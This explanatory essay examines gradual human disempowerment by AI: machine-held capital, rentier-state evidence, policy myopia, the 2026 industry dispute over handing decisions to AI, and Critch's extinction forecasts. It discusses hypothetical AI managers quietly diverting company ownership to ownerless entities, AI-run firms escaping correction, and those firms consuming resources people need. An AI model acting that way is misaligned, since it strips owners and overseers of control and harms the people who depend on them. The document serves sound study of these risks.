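Beren's main historical evidence is the landed aristocracy, which dominated most societies before the industrial revolution and lost that position over the next 100 to 200 years. Historians have explained its decline in Britain in similar ways. In major works from the 1960s to the 1990s, they blamed falling farmland values from the 1870s and the aristocrats' dependence on land, luxurious lives and disdain for commerce, according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022).

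The records of what hereditary peers left when they died fit this account badly. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found that the decline began only after the First World War, when Britain had been industrial for about a century. They found no link between the peers' wealth and the price of farmland. The peers' share of wealth shrank over the 20th century, but so did that of other rich people, which means that owning the wrong kind of capital cannot be the whole explanation.

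The average British peer left more than £20 million at death in the early 20th century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, all in today's money, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. These figures exclude wealth in trusts, which became more attractive as inheritance taxes rose, so the real fall was probably smaller. The timing of the fall suggests that war and politics reduced peers' wealth more than competition from cleverer investors did.

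But the peers may have been unusually lucky. When a reader of Beren's post remarked that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, another replied that this counts only the survivors, and mentioned the French royals and the Qing dynasty. The peerage was also a tiny part of the landowning class. There were only 168 English peers in 1707, and their records reveal little about smaller landowners. The records also don't rule out a relative decline during the 19th century, since other people's fortunes could have grown faster while the peers stayed rich.

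A more basic problem with the comparison is that the industrialists worked for themselves. One commenter asks what would have happened if the aristocrats had owned, say, 90% of the capital, and 90% of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer. AI that reliably serves its owners would put people in the position of those aristocrats. The aristocracy's history is therefore a warning about independent AI systems but is little evidence about obedient ones.

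### Control without title

Owners can lose control of their wealth much faster than they lose legal ownership of it. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a million shareholders with $1,000 each. If its managers waste $50 million, each shareholder loses $50, which is less than it would cost to find out what happened. An investor who owns a little of every company has even less reason to look closely at any one of them. Beren concludes that shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and expects them to have even less influence over AI managers that are faster and better informed than the shareholders are.

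Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, likewise expect companies to let AI make more of their decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. This kind of control could spread without having to compound from 0.1%. If most large companies appointed AI managers within ten years, machines would control most corporate wealth while their legal share was still close to zero. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) distinguish between controlling capital and receiving income from it. Someone with non-voting shares, for example, gets dividends but has no say in how the company earns them.

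AI managers might even use their control of companies to shift legal ownership away from people. Suppose people own all 100 shares of a company, and its AI manager issues 100 new ones to an ownerless foundation in exchange for nearly worthless software. People would then own only half the company. A court could cancel the deal, but only if a shareholder noticed it and sued. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a similar danger, in which some nobles make the law and the kingdom's finances so complicated that the others lose out through due process instead of violence.

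### Inequality among people

Compounding wealth could make people much more unequal even if machines owned none of it. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 in a fully automated economy, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. People own all the machines in this forecast, so the machine share is zero, and the forecast is not evidence that it would grow.

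*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI systems manage their own earnings and the fraction of physical capital they own tends towards 100%, while inequality among people may be fairly limited. In the extreme, machines could own 99% of everything and people could divide the last 1% equally, giving a Gini coefficient of 0 among people.

Much of the economic research is about the gap between rich and poor people, and does not settle whether machines will own anything. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on earlier work that links automation to income and wealth inequality through a generalised version of the economist Thomas Piketty's gap between the return on capital and the rate of economic growth. It also cites a finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income comes from housing and firms' power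 to charge high prices, not from productive machines. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether labour's share will fall to zero and whether a global capital tax is the only way to limit inequality.

To show that machine-held wealth is growing, researchers would have to measure the assets of entities that have no residual claimant and compare the growth of those assets with that of household wealth. Machines' share of wealth can rise even while inequality among people falls. For example, if the world's richest person left everything to a foundation run by an AI that nobody could dismiss, wealth would be more equal among people, but machines would own more of the total.

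## How would economic dependence cost people their political power?

If machines held 90% of the world's wealth, people would still have all the votes. They could tax that wealth, regulate its use or dissolve the entities that held it, and voters with little property have often done such things to people with a lot. The scenario therefore needs to explain why voting would stop giving people this power. The best-known explanation comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They argue that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people, which AI would change.

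### Six claims about being needed

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and shopping, and also without trying, because human work and thought keep them going.
3. If they come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
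4. Where they already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. They affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse. A company can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that increase its profits.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

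Nobody is in charge of supplying coffee, but farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because coffee drinkers have money, and most of them have money because they work. Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need educated workers, so they pay for schools. They also need taxpayers who mostly pay without resisting and soldiers willing to risk their lives, and in return they have often had to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs officers who obey. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot.

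Being needed has never been enough to give people a say in government. Medieval kings needed peasants and soldiers but did not let them vote. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that many dictators have held power while depending on people, as long as they kept them alive and working and did not provoke a revolt. So a ruler's dependence on people seems to set a minimum standard for how he treats them, and elections, courts and a free press secure anything better. AI would remove the ruler's reason to meet that minimum. People disagree about whether the protections those institutions provide can survive once rulers no longer need people.

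### From wages to a monthly payment

States currently get most of their revenue from people's work. Suppose a state raises 80% of its annual budget by taxing wages and purchases. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the state could lose around 40% of its budget, so it has to take strikers seriously. It also has a financial reason to pay for schools and clinics, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax.

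Suppose machines take over people's jobs and the state loses its revenue from wage taxes. It taxes the automated companies instead, and they soon provide 95% of its revenue. People still need an income, so the state pays them one, which costs 60% of its revenue. They may live well on it, but they can no longer deprive the government of money by going on strike, because nobody has a job. The government, however, could save money by stopping the payments to a rebellious region.

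Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Redistribution gives people an income, as intended, but it also makes them depend on the state for nearly everything just when the state needs very little from them. A government facing an election in two years would probably not dare to stop anyone's payments. But this shift in dependence makes ignoring people less risky, which matters most if a government is already tempted to delay the election.

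People whose government ignores them can still protest or, as a last resort, revolt. This works partly because police and soldiers come from the population they are supposed to control, and some will refuse to hurt it. A government that used automated forces would not face this kind of refusal. AI surveillance might also let a government predict unrest and stop it before many people had gathered.

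The law could also become harder to challenge. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. If the planning rules ran to 40,000 pages that no person had read in full, a citizen who wanted to object to a planning decision would need AI to tell her whether she had grounds.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace their workers with AI. AI administration would be cheaper and faster. If the government could control them, AI officials would not take bribes or build a following of their own. A country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind rivals that did not. The early results could be popular, with less crime and better public services.

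### How money, law and culture reinforce one another

Companies, governments and the public influence each other, which can either correct problems or do harm. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both government policy and what people thought of smoking.

Suppose automated companies would earn more if towns could not refuse solar farms. The companies fund candidates who promise to end the towns' right to refuse, and the AI assistants that most people get their news from call the change a sensible reform. The law passes, profits rise, and the companies have more to spend on the next campaign. No one has to plan this sequence, because each step makes sense to whoever takes it.

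Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out, because they needed living people to believe them and pass them on. AI might remove this safeguard. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read, an idea could spread no matter how much it harmed them. Human culture might also flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

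Asking the government to protect culture shifts the burden again, this time to the government. If the government decides what AI systems may tell people, it gains power over what people think of it.

### The intelligence curse

In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a closely related problem the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil and minerals can lead to worse government because a country's rulers can live on the resource and neglect the people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have this effect far more widely, because once AI does the work, governments and companies will get a better return from investing in AI than in people.

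For example, a state might spend $200,000 on educating a child who will go on to pay $400,000 in tax. If machines do all the work, she will pay almost none. Spending the same $200,000 on a power line to a data centre might bring in plenty of tax, so a government that cared only about revenue would fund the power line instead of her education.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. Advanced countries built their welfare states partly to prevent the revolutions that industrialisation might have caused. If elites no longer need the population for production or defence, they have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. People might also stop learning skills in which AI will outdo them, which would make them worth even less to employers. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an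 unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

Carvalho worries mainly about the people who will control AI, so the danger Carvalho describes is closer to an oligarchy than to a machine-owned economy. But the incentive does not depend on human owners. An ownerless company would have as little use for an educated population as an oligarch would, and it would have no owner who might act differently out of conscience or concern for their grandchildren.

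Real governments care about more than revenue, and they spend a great deal on people who will never pay it back. Researchers can check whether governments treat people worse when they don't need to tax them, because some governments already get most of their money from oil.

### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its money from resources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. A few sites produce most of a country's oil, so a government can easily capture the income. It then has less need to ask its citizens for money or to give them a say in return. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning* (2018) sums up this theory as "no taxation, no representation". This can happen even when citizens are rich, as in Qatar, where they are among the richest people in the world and an emir rules them.

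The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Petroleum also goes along with violent conflict in some low- and middle-income countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Much of the earlier research compared countries with one another, but Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Bad government might also cause dependence on oil by ruining every other industry. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time, asking, for example, whether Mexico became less democratic as its oil income rose. They found no systematic tendency for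 this to happen.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, used the same data and models to look at different periods. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil has clearly made it harder for countries to become democracies. Their explanation is that Western companies controlled much of the oil money until governments in developing countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Gaps in the data also caused some of the disagreement. When Lall filled these in with statistical estimates, the results supported Andersen and Ross.

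A later study, *Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in the late 20th century, but after 15 years the oil countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend. The rise was about 13 points where the decline began after 1980, and about 20 points among larger producers.

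These results make it fairly likely that income from outside the population helps autocrats stay in power. According to Andersen and Ross, oil caused political harm only once governments received the money. If a government taxes AI companies heavily, it resembles an oil state after the 1970s. If it cannot tax them, the money strengthens whoever keeps it, and the government may be too poor to pay its citizens anything.

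Most of the evidence concerns autocracies that fail to become democratic, so it is less useful for judging whether democracies would collapse. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. *Natural Resources* (Van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done better than most, and Botswana was also holding elections before its first big diamond mine opened. Democracies with sound institutions may therefore cope with AI income too.

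Norway has remained a democracy with a large income from oil, but it still taxes its people's work and needs them as nurses, judges and soldiers. Democracy would be much harder to sustain if the state needed nobody. Even the most oil-dependent dictatorship needs people to guard its rulers. AI could take over that job too, so it could weaken people's political power more than oil does.

### Could everyone be like a pensioner?

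Pensioners are hard to reconcile with the argument by Kulveit and his co-authors that economic dependence would cost people their political power. Most of them do no paid work, and many live largely on money from the state, yet politicians court them. In almost every year since 2011, the British government has raised the state pension by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest.

People also don't need to pay much tax to have a say. In 2012, the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. They could still vote, and Romney lost. Mowshowitz, who cites the remark, doubts that the link between tax and representation is very important. He thinks ordinary people's limited influence comes more from what they could do if a government went too far, such as rebel or refuse to work.

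If everyone lived on a state payment, they would make up the whole electorate, which should make them even more powerful than pensioners are now. But they might lack pensioners' other advantages. Workers support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves. Many pensioners own their homes, and most people think pensioners have earned their income. The unemployed also vote and live on money from the state, but politicians rarely court them as they court pensioners.

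Pensioners also rely on other people's work to make their votes count. When a party wins an election by promising higher pensions, officials pay out the money, and judges and police would act against a minister who tried to keep it. With machines in those jobs, the election result would take effect only if whoever instructed the machines respected it.

People who live on a monthly payment funded by company taxes have strong reason to vote for a larger payment and against any party that wants to break up those companies. Their votes could protect their income, yet they might never risk using them to change the economy's direction.

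Pensioners show that people can stop working and keep their political power, at least while others still work. But their example is not evidence of what would happen once nobody's work was needed to carry out the voters' decision.

### Can voters still tax, regulate and organise?

Voters can act if they see the danger while the government still needs them. Shulman's point about the production web also applies here, because a few governments have authority over most of the AI industry and could agree on rules.

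According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that people will own AI systems and therefore control them, and that the danger would require AI systems to coordinate against people. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems run on their own because it is more efficient, and that the argument does not require AI systems to coordinate. The exchange between Critch and Christiano suggests that Cowen has a point about systems that reliably serve their owners, but most voters are not among those owners.

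Mowshowitz also expects rules to be hard to enforce. Taxing AI income requires distinguishing it from human income, which will be difficult if most people do what an AI advises. A law that requires a human decision-maker would have the same loophole as Ohio's bill, because that person could sign whatever the software proposes. Even an honest supervisor can do little if she cannot understand the decision and her employer will replace her for slowing things down. Taxes and rules are still possible, and governments already collect plenty of tax from companies that try to avoid it, but a law can stay in force for years after it has stopped having much effect.

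Voters may also act late. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected one on their own job. People who expect AI to affect mainly other workers are unlikely to base their vote on it.

AI could help citizens, though. Today, a law that costs ten million people $10 each and earns one company $100 million will usually have a lobbyist for it and hardly anyone against it, because few people will spend a week reading a bill to save $10. An AI assistant could read every bill for each of them, find the others who would lose money, and draft a joint objection the same day. This would remove a long-standing advantage that small, rich groups have over large, poor ones.

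How much AI assistants would help citizens organise politically depends on what the citizens can do once they have organised. Ten million well-coordinated voters can remove a government that respects elections, but they cannot threaten a strike if none of them has a job. They would also need assistants that worked for them. If a company that wanted a law they opposed also supplied the assistants, or if the government could read their plans, the citizens might be easier to manage than before.

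### Policy myopia

Voters and politicians might also keep their formal powers and forget how to use them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, blames a habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden dangers. It describes three stages that feed one another:

1. AI systems that select information for its power to hold attention make short, dramatic problems look more urgent than large, slow ones. Institutions move their money and staff accordingly.
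2. The people who worked on the slow problems leave or move to emergency work. After enough crises, an institution no longer has anyone who could question the AI's recommendations, and rebuilding that expertise would mean taking money from the next emergency.
3. The AI systems go on applying the values that their designers gave them decades earlier. People's values have changed, but nobody has the skill or standing to correct the systems.

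Suppose a water authority has two engineers who check its software's flood forecasts. During a drought, it moves both of them to a hotline for angry customers. The software's forecasts are good that year, so the authority doesn't refill the posts. Ten years later, the board still approves the plans, but no one at the authority could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are formal ways to contest AI decisions and high-impact problems are guaranteed attention. Sahoo concludes that such measures only delay the loss, because they rely on the expertise that is disappearing. These timings follow from a model's assumptions, not from measurements of any government, so they are poor evidence about when, or whether, the loss will happen. But organisations do lose skills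 that they stop using, and they often cut prevention first because its successes are invisible.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, asks whether civilisation was organised around human flourishing to begin with. If it was not, the decline may have started long before AI. The same doubt applies to Kulveit's first claim, but that claim is only that institutions serve people fairly well, and even badly run institutions can get worse.

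### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026, some people who build AI were treating the loss of human control as settled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no future for humanity after superintelligence except permanent rule by an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. He said people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay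 based on the lecture, notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so is safe. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational or even unethical.

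Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values, and distribute resources accordingly. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

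Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He called letting AI govern a terrible idea and compared it to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He was more positive about letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, though he thought some uses might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs. He also wanted limits on how independently AI may build the next generation of AI. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

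The rival executives took much the same position on government by AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and said there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Elon Musk was less hopeful and repeated his long-held view that people will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives.

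Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without building anything different. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). None of these statements is impartial, because all these companies compete for customers and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier.

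Outside observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer such support from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial is consistent with Amodei's public record, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable because everyone who uses an AI agent hands it some decisions.

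Amodei's line between governing and completing a task is less clear for a finance ministry than for a car. Drafting a budget is a task. But if ministers have signed every AI draft unchanged for ten years, and no longer employ anyone who could write a different one, the AI is in effect setting the budget, although nobody voted to let it govern. A company leader could sincerely oppose government by AI, as nearly all of these executives say they do, while selling the tools that bring it about one task at a time. Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a workable plan to prevent this, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

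## How does this outcome differ from human extinction, and would it still be a catastrophe?

The AI company employee quoted by Teslo preferred permanent rule by a benevolent AI to everyone dying, and most people would probably agree that extinction is worse. Yet both outcomes may be existential catastrophes, events that permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies.

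| | Human extinction | Machine-owned economy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is alive | Nobody | Most or all people |
| Living standards | None | Possibly higher than today's, but below subsistence if people can no longer afford land, energy or food |
| Who decides | Machines, if any are left | People decide about their private lives; AI systems decide about investment, infrastructure and, in effect, much of the law |
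| Speed | Hours in a war, decades if the land and water run out | Probably years or decades |
| Cause | A takeover, a war, a disease or the loss of something people need to live | Purchases, contracts and promotions, most of them legal |
| Can people undo it? | No | Perhaps, for as long as they can enforce laws, take back assets and run essential services |

Neither speed nor intention reliably distinguishes this outcome from human extinction. In one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries build systems that detect an attack and automatically destroy the attacker. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, though nobody wanted it. In a second version, people have to approve the launch, but the faulty system gives them false information and they have orders to retaliate. The production web, another story in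 the same post, also ends in extinction, but takes years to get there.

### Where the scenario fits among existential catastrophes

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which means roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

1. **Extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
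2. **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
3. **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is very bad and that nobody can put right.
4. **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A permanent machine-owned economy fits flawed realisation best, since companies that reinvest all their earnings would probably keep improving their technology. It would instead count as subsequent ruination if people governed a mature civilisation well for a few centuries and then lost control of it. Stagnation is less likely, although a group of AI-run firms might cause it by keeping out every new competitor.

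In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse) and a world whose civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). This scenario belongs in the last class if it belongs in any of them.

Ord classifies unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses an example from Scott Alexander to illustrate the kind nobody wants. The society in his example has two rules, which are that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and that everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Critch's company boards face a milder version of this problem, because each would like to keep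 meeting its automated chief executive but can't safely be the only one that does.

In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. A machine-owned economy would be an enforced dystopia if a small group profited from it and used automated police to protect it. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system. The woman in the town might well vote for the system she lives under, because it pays her every month and her flat is nicer than her parents' was.

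The same economy could move from one kind to another, for example if people welcomed it while the payments were generous and came to hate it when the payments shrank. The remedy would then change too, because people who all dislike a system need a way to act together, people who have one forced on them need power, and people who like it first need a reason to want something else.

### Why permanence matters

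None of these classes applies to a loss that people can reverse. Bostrom's early work on existential risk made the same distinction for individuals, counting a life sentence or severe permanent brain damage as a terminal outcome, alongside death. A ten-year sentence would not qualify, even in a terrible prison. Likewise, if machines ran the economy for sixty years and people then took it back, the period might be considered a disaster, but most of humanity's future would still be ahead.

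A loss of collective control can become permanent even if people could reverse it at first. If each 25-year generation has a 5% chance of regaining control, the chance that people still lack it after 1,000 years is about 13%. If that 5% chance instead halves with each generation, because fewer people know how things work, the chance that they never regain control is about 90%. The first generation has the same 5% chance in both cases, so it could not tell from that chance whether the loss was temporary or permanent.

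*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way of restoring it. They could still be alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, something to replace it with and institutions that can change the arrangement.

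To recover from a machine-owned economy, people would need at least three things. They would have to control enforcement, so that police and soldiers carried out court orders against AI-run firms. They would need to be able to reverse ownership by law, which means finding a firm's assets, dissolving the firm and transferring what it holds. A court order has little effect on digital coins if only an AI has the key. People would also have to be able to run the water, power and food supply throughout the change, either themselves or with machines they controlled.

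Two disputes from the 1950s show why legal ownership isn't enough to guarantee control. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it walked out that September. Egypt kept the canal open with its own pilots and new ones it hired abroad. Iran had nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and occupied the refinery, but British technicians left and a boycott stopped nearly all oil exports. In 1953, Britain and the United States backed a coup that removed Iran's prime minister.

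A government that seized a production web might be in Iran's position, because the seized factories would depend on suppliers and customers that also belonged to the web. The town in the earlier example would be better off if it employed twenty people who could run the waterworks without the firm's software. Even if they never had to, the council could refuse the next solar farm without risking the water supply.

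### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk imagines one terrible event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis. It holds that superintelligent AI would cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's claim that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history.

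Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from AI add up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. People usually treat many of these harms, such as false information, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social problems. For example, AI-written propaganda might destroy trust in a country's elections while cyberattacks weaken its banks and unemployment drains the government's budget. A long power cut that the country would once have survived could then cause its institutions to collapse together.

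A machine-owned economy also develops gradually, but it need not end in collapse. The power supply and hospitals might become more reliable every year. Sienicki and Sienicki separately describe this path, in which authority passes to AI, people's real influence shrinks, and the ways of restoring it disappear. A government that watched for growing disorder might therefore notice the start of Kasirzadeh's path but miss this one.

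AI companies' own tests might also miss a gradual loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among the risks that AI companies typically test for.

The two gradual paths could still meet. If one AI model ran most of a country's farms, lorries and shops, a single fault could stop the food supply, and few people would know how to restart it. After decades of comfortable dependence, an ordinary breakdown would then become Kasirzadeh's triggering event.

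### Would people eventually die out?

In Critch's story, the comfortable period doesn't last. By the time people are certain that the automated companies' aims conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic supplies. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

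A faster version becomes unstoppable in little more than a year. Automated organisations build free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. They also give many homeowners cars and yachts so that the owners won't support regulation. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People in this story are better off than ever a few months before the factories spread, so their comfort is not evidence that they are safe.

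Oxygen is the least convincing item on Critch's list. The air contains so much of it that burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take tens of thousands of years to use it up. Heat would be a problem much sooner. If an economy used 100 times as much energy as today's and got it from nuclear reactors, its waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 1,000 times today's energy use, the warming would be well over 10°C. Machines could avoid this by moving their industry into space, but if nobody could make them do it, they would need their own reason to.

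People could also lose what they need because too few suppliers provide it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. For example, a fertiliser plant might close because machines don't need food. The shortages would probably be uneven, so people might have unlimited entertainment and very cheap drugs but be unable to find some necessities.

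Extinction is much harder to explain than hardship. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different conditions, and some of them might adapt to almost anything. If machines bought up the best farmland, billions of people might starve while others survived on land that the machines didn't want. For everyone to die, something would have to make the whole planet uninhabitable, or someone would have to hunt down the survivors. The argument that people would lose control does not show that either would happen.

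### Keeping people alive would be cheap

A rich enough economy could support everyone with a small share of its output. If the economy were 100 times its current size, providing everything people consume today would take about 1% of its output. It would reach that size in about 28 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI case.

Competition would give machines only a weak reason to cut this 1%. Suppose two groups of automated firms start at the same size and reinvest all their income, except that one spends 1% of it on people. If the other group grows by 18% a year, the group that spends on people grows by about 17.8%. It would take around 450 years to fall to half the other's size, and its spending on people would shrink as a share of its income long before then.

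But an economy can afford something without anyone providing it. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet more than 600 million people don't get enough to eat. They go hungry because they lack money, or because war or bad government keeps food from them, and a richer world economy doesn't automatically fix either problem.

People could support themselves if they kept enough property. If they owned a tenth of an economy 100 times the size of today's, they would be about ten times as rich as now, on average. Machines could own the other 90% without anyone going hungry, as long as the law still protected people's share and people with property supported those without.

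The 1% figure also assumes that the things people need stay cheap. If a tenth of what people spend today goes on land and energy, and those prices rise a hundredfold along with the economy, the same consumption would cost about 11% of output. The figure also leaves out the output lost by limiting what machines do. Feeding everyone might take 1% of output, but keeping the Earth cool enough for them might mean giving up half of the industry that machines would otherwise build there.

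The low cost of supporting people is a good reason to doubt that competition alone would kill them, but a much weaker reason to expect them to survive if they have lost their property and machines do not care about them.

### Critch's forecast

Critch has put unusually high numbers on these dangers. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. The other 85% had two parts:

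- **Early loss of control, 35%.** People lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and it leads to their extinction. Critch put 28 of these 35 points before 2030, meaning that extinction would become unavoidable by then and everyone would be dead before 2040.
- **Gradual loss of control, 50%.** People survive the arrival of AGI but hand over the Earth to it step by step, and then die from pollution, lack of resources, war or a combination of these. Critch put 40 of these 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

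In the comments under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of the post, Critch confirmed that the two parts don't overlap. His estimates therefore imply that if people survive the first danger, they have about a 77% chance of dying from the second (50 out of the remaining 65). The last 15% covers all the futures in which people live on, including those with a comfortable machine-owned economy.

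These numbers are one person's forecast from October 2024, and Critch did not derive them from a model that others could check. Critch also predicted that AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. Critch had co-founded a healthcare start-up and argues in the post that such businesses can help prevent extinction.

In the 2021 stories, competition pushed people out even though nobody wanted it to. In explaining the 50% in 2024, Critch gave more weight to "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate this and to gain power by helping it along. Some might think humanity deserves to disappear, some might see AI as humanity's children, and others might care more about their own goals. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps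 as many as 10%, already felt this way.

This partly answers Christiano, who had asked why a firm that served its owners would turn against them. If the owners did not mind people dying out, that might happen without the firm turning against them. AI that did exactly as it was told would then make the problem worse.

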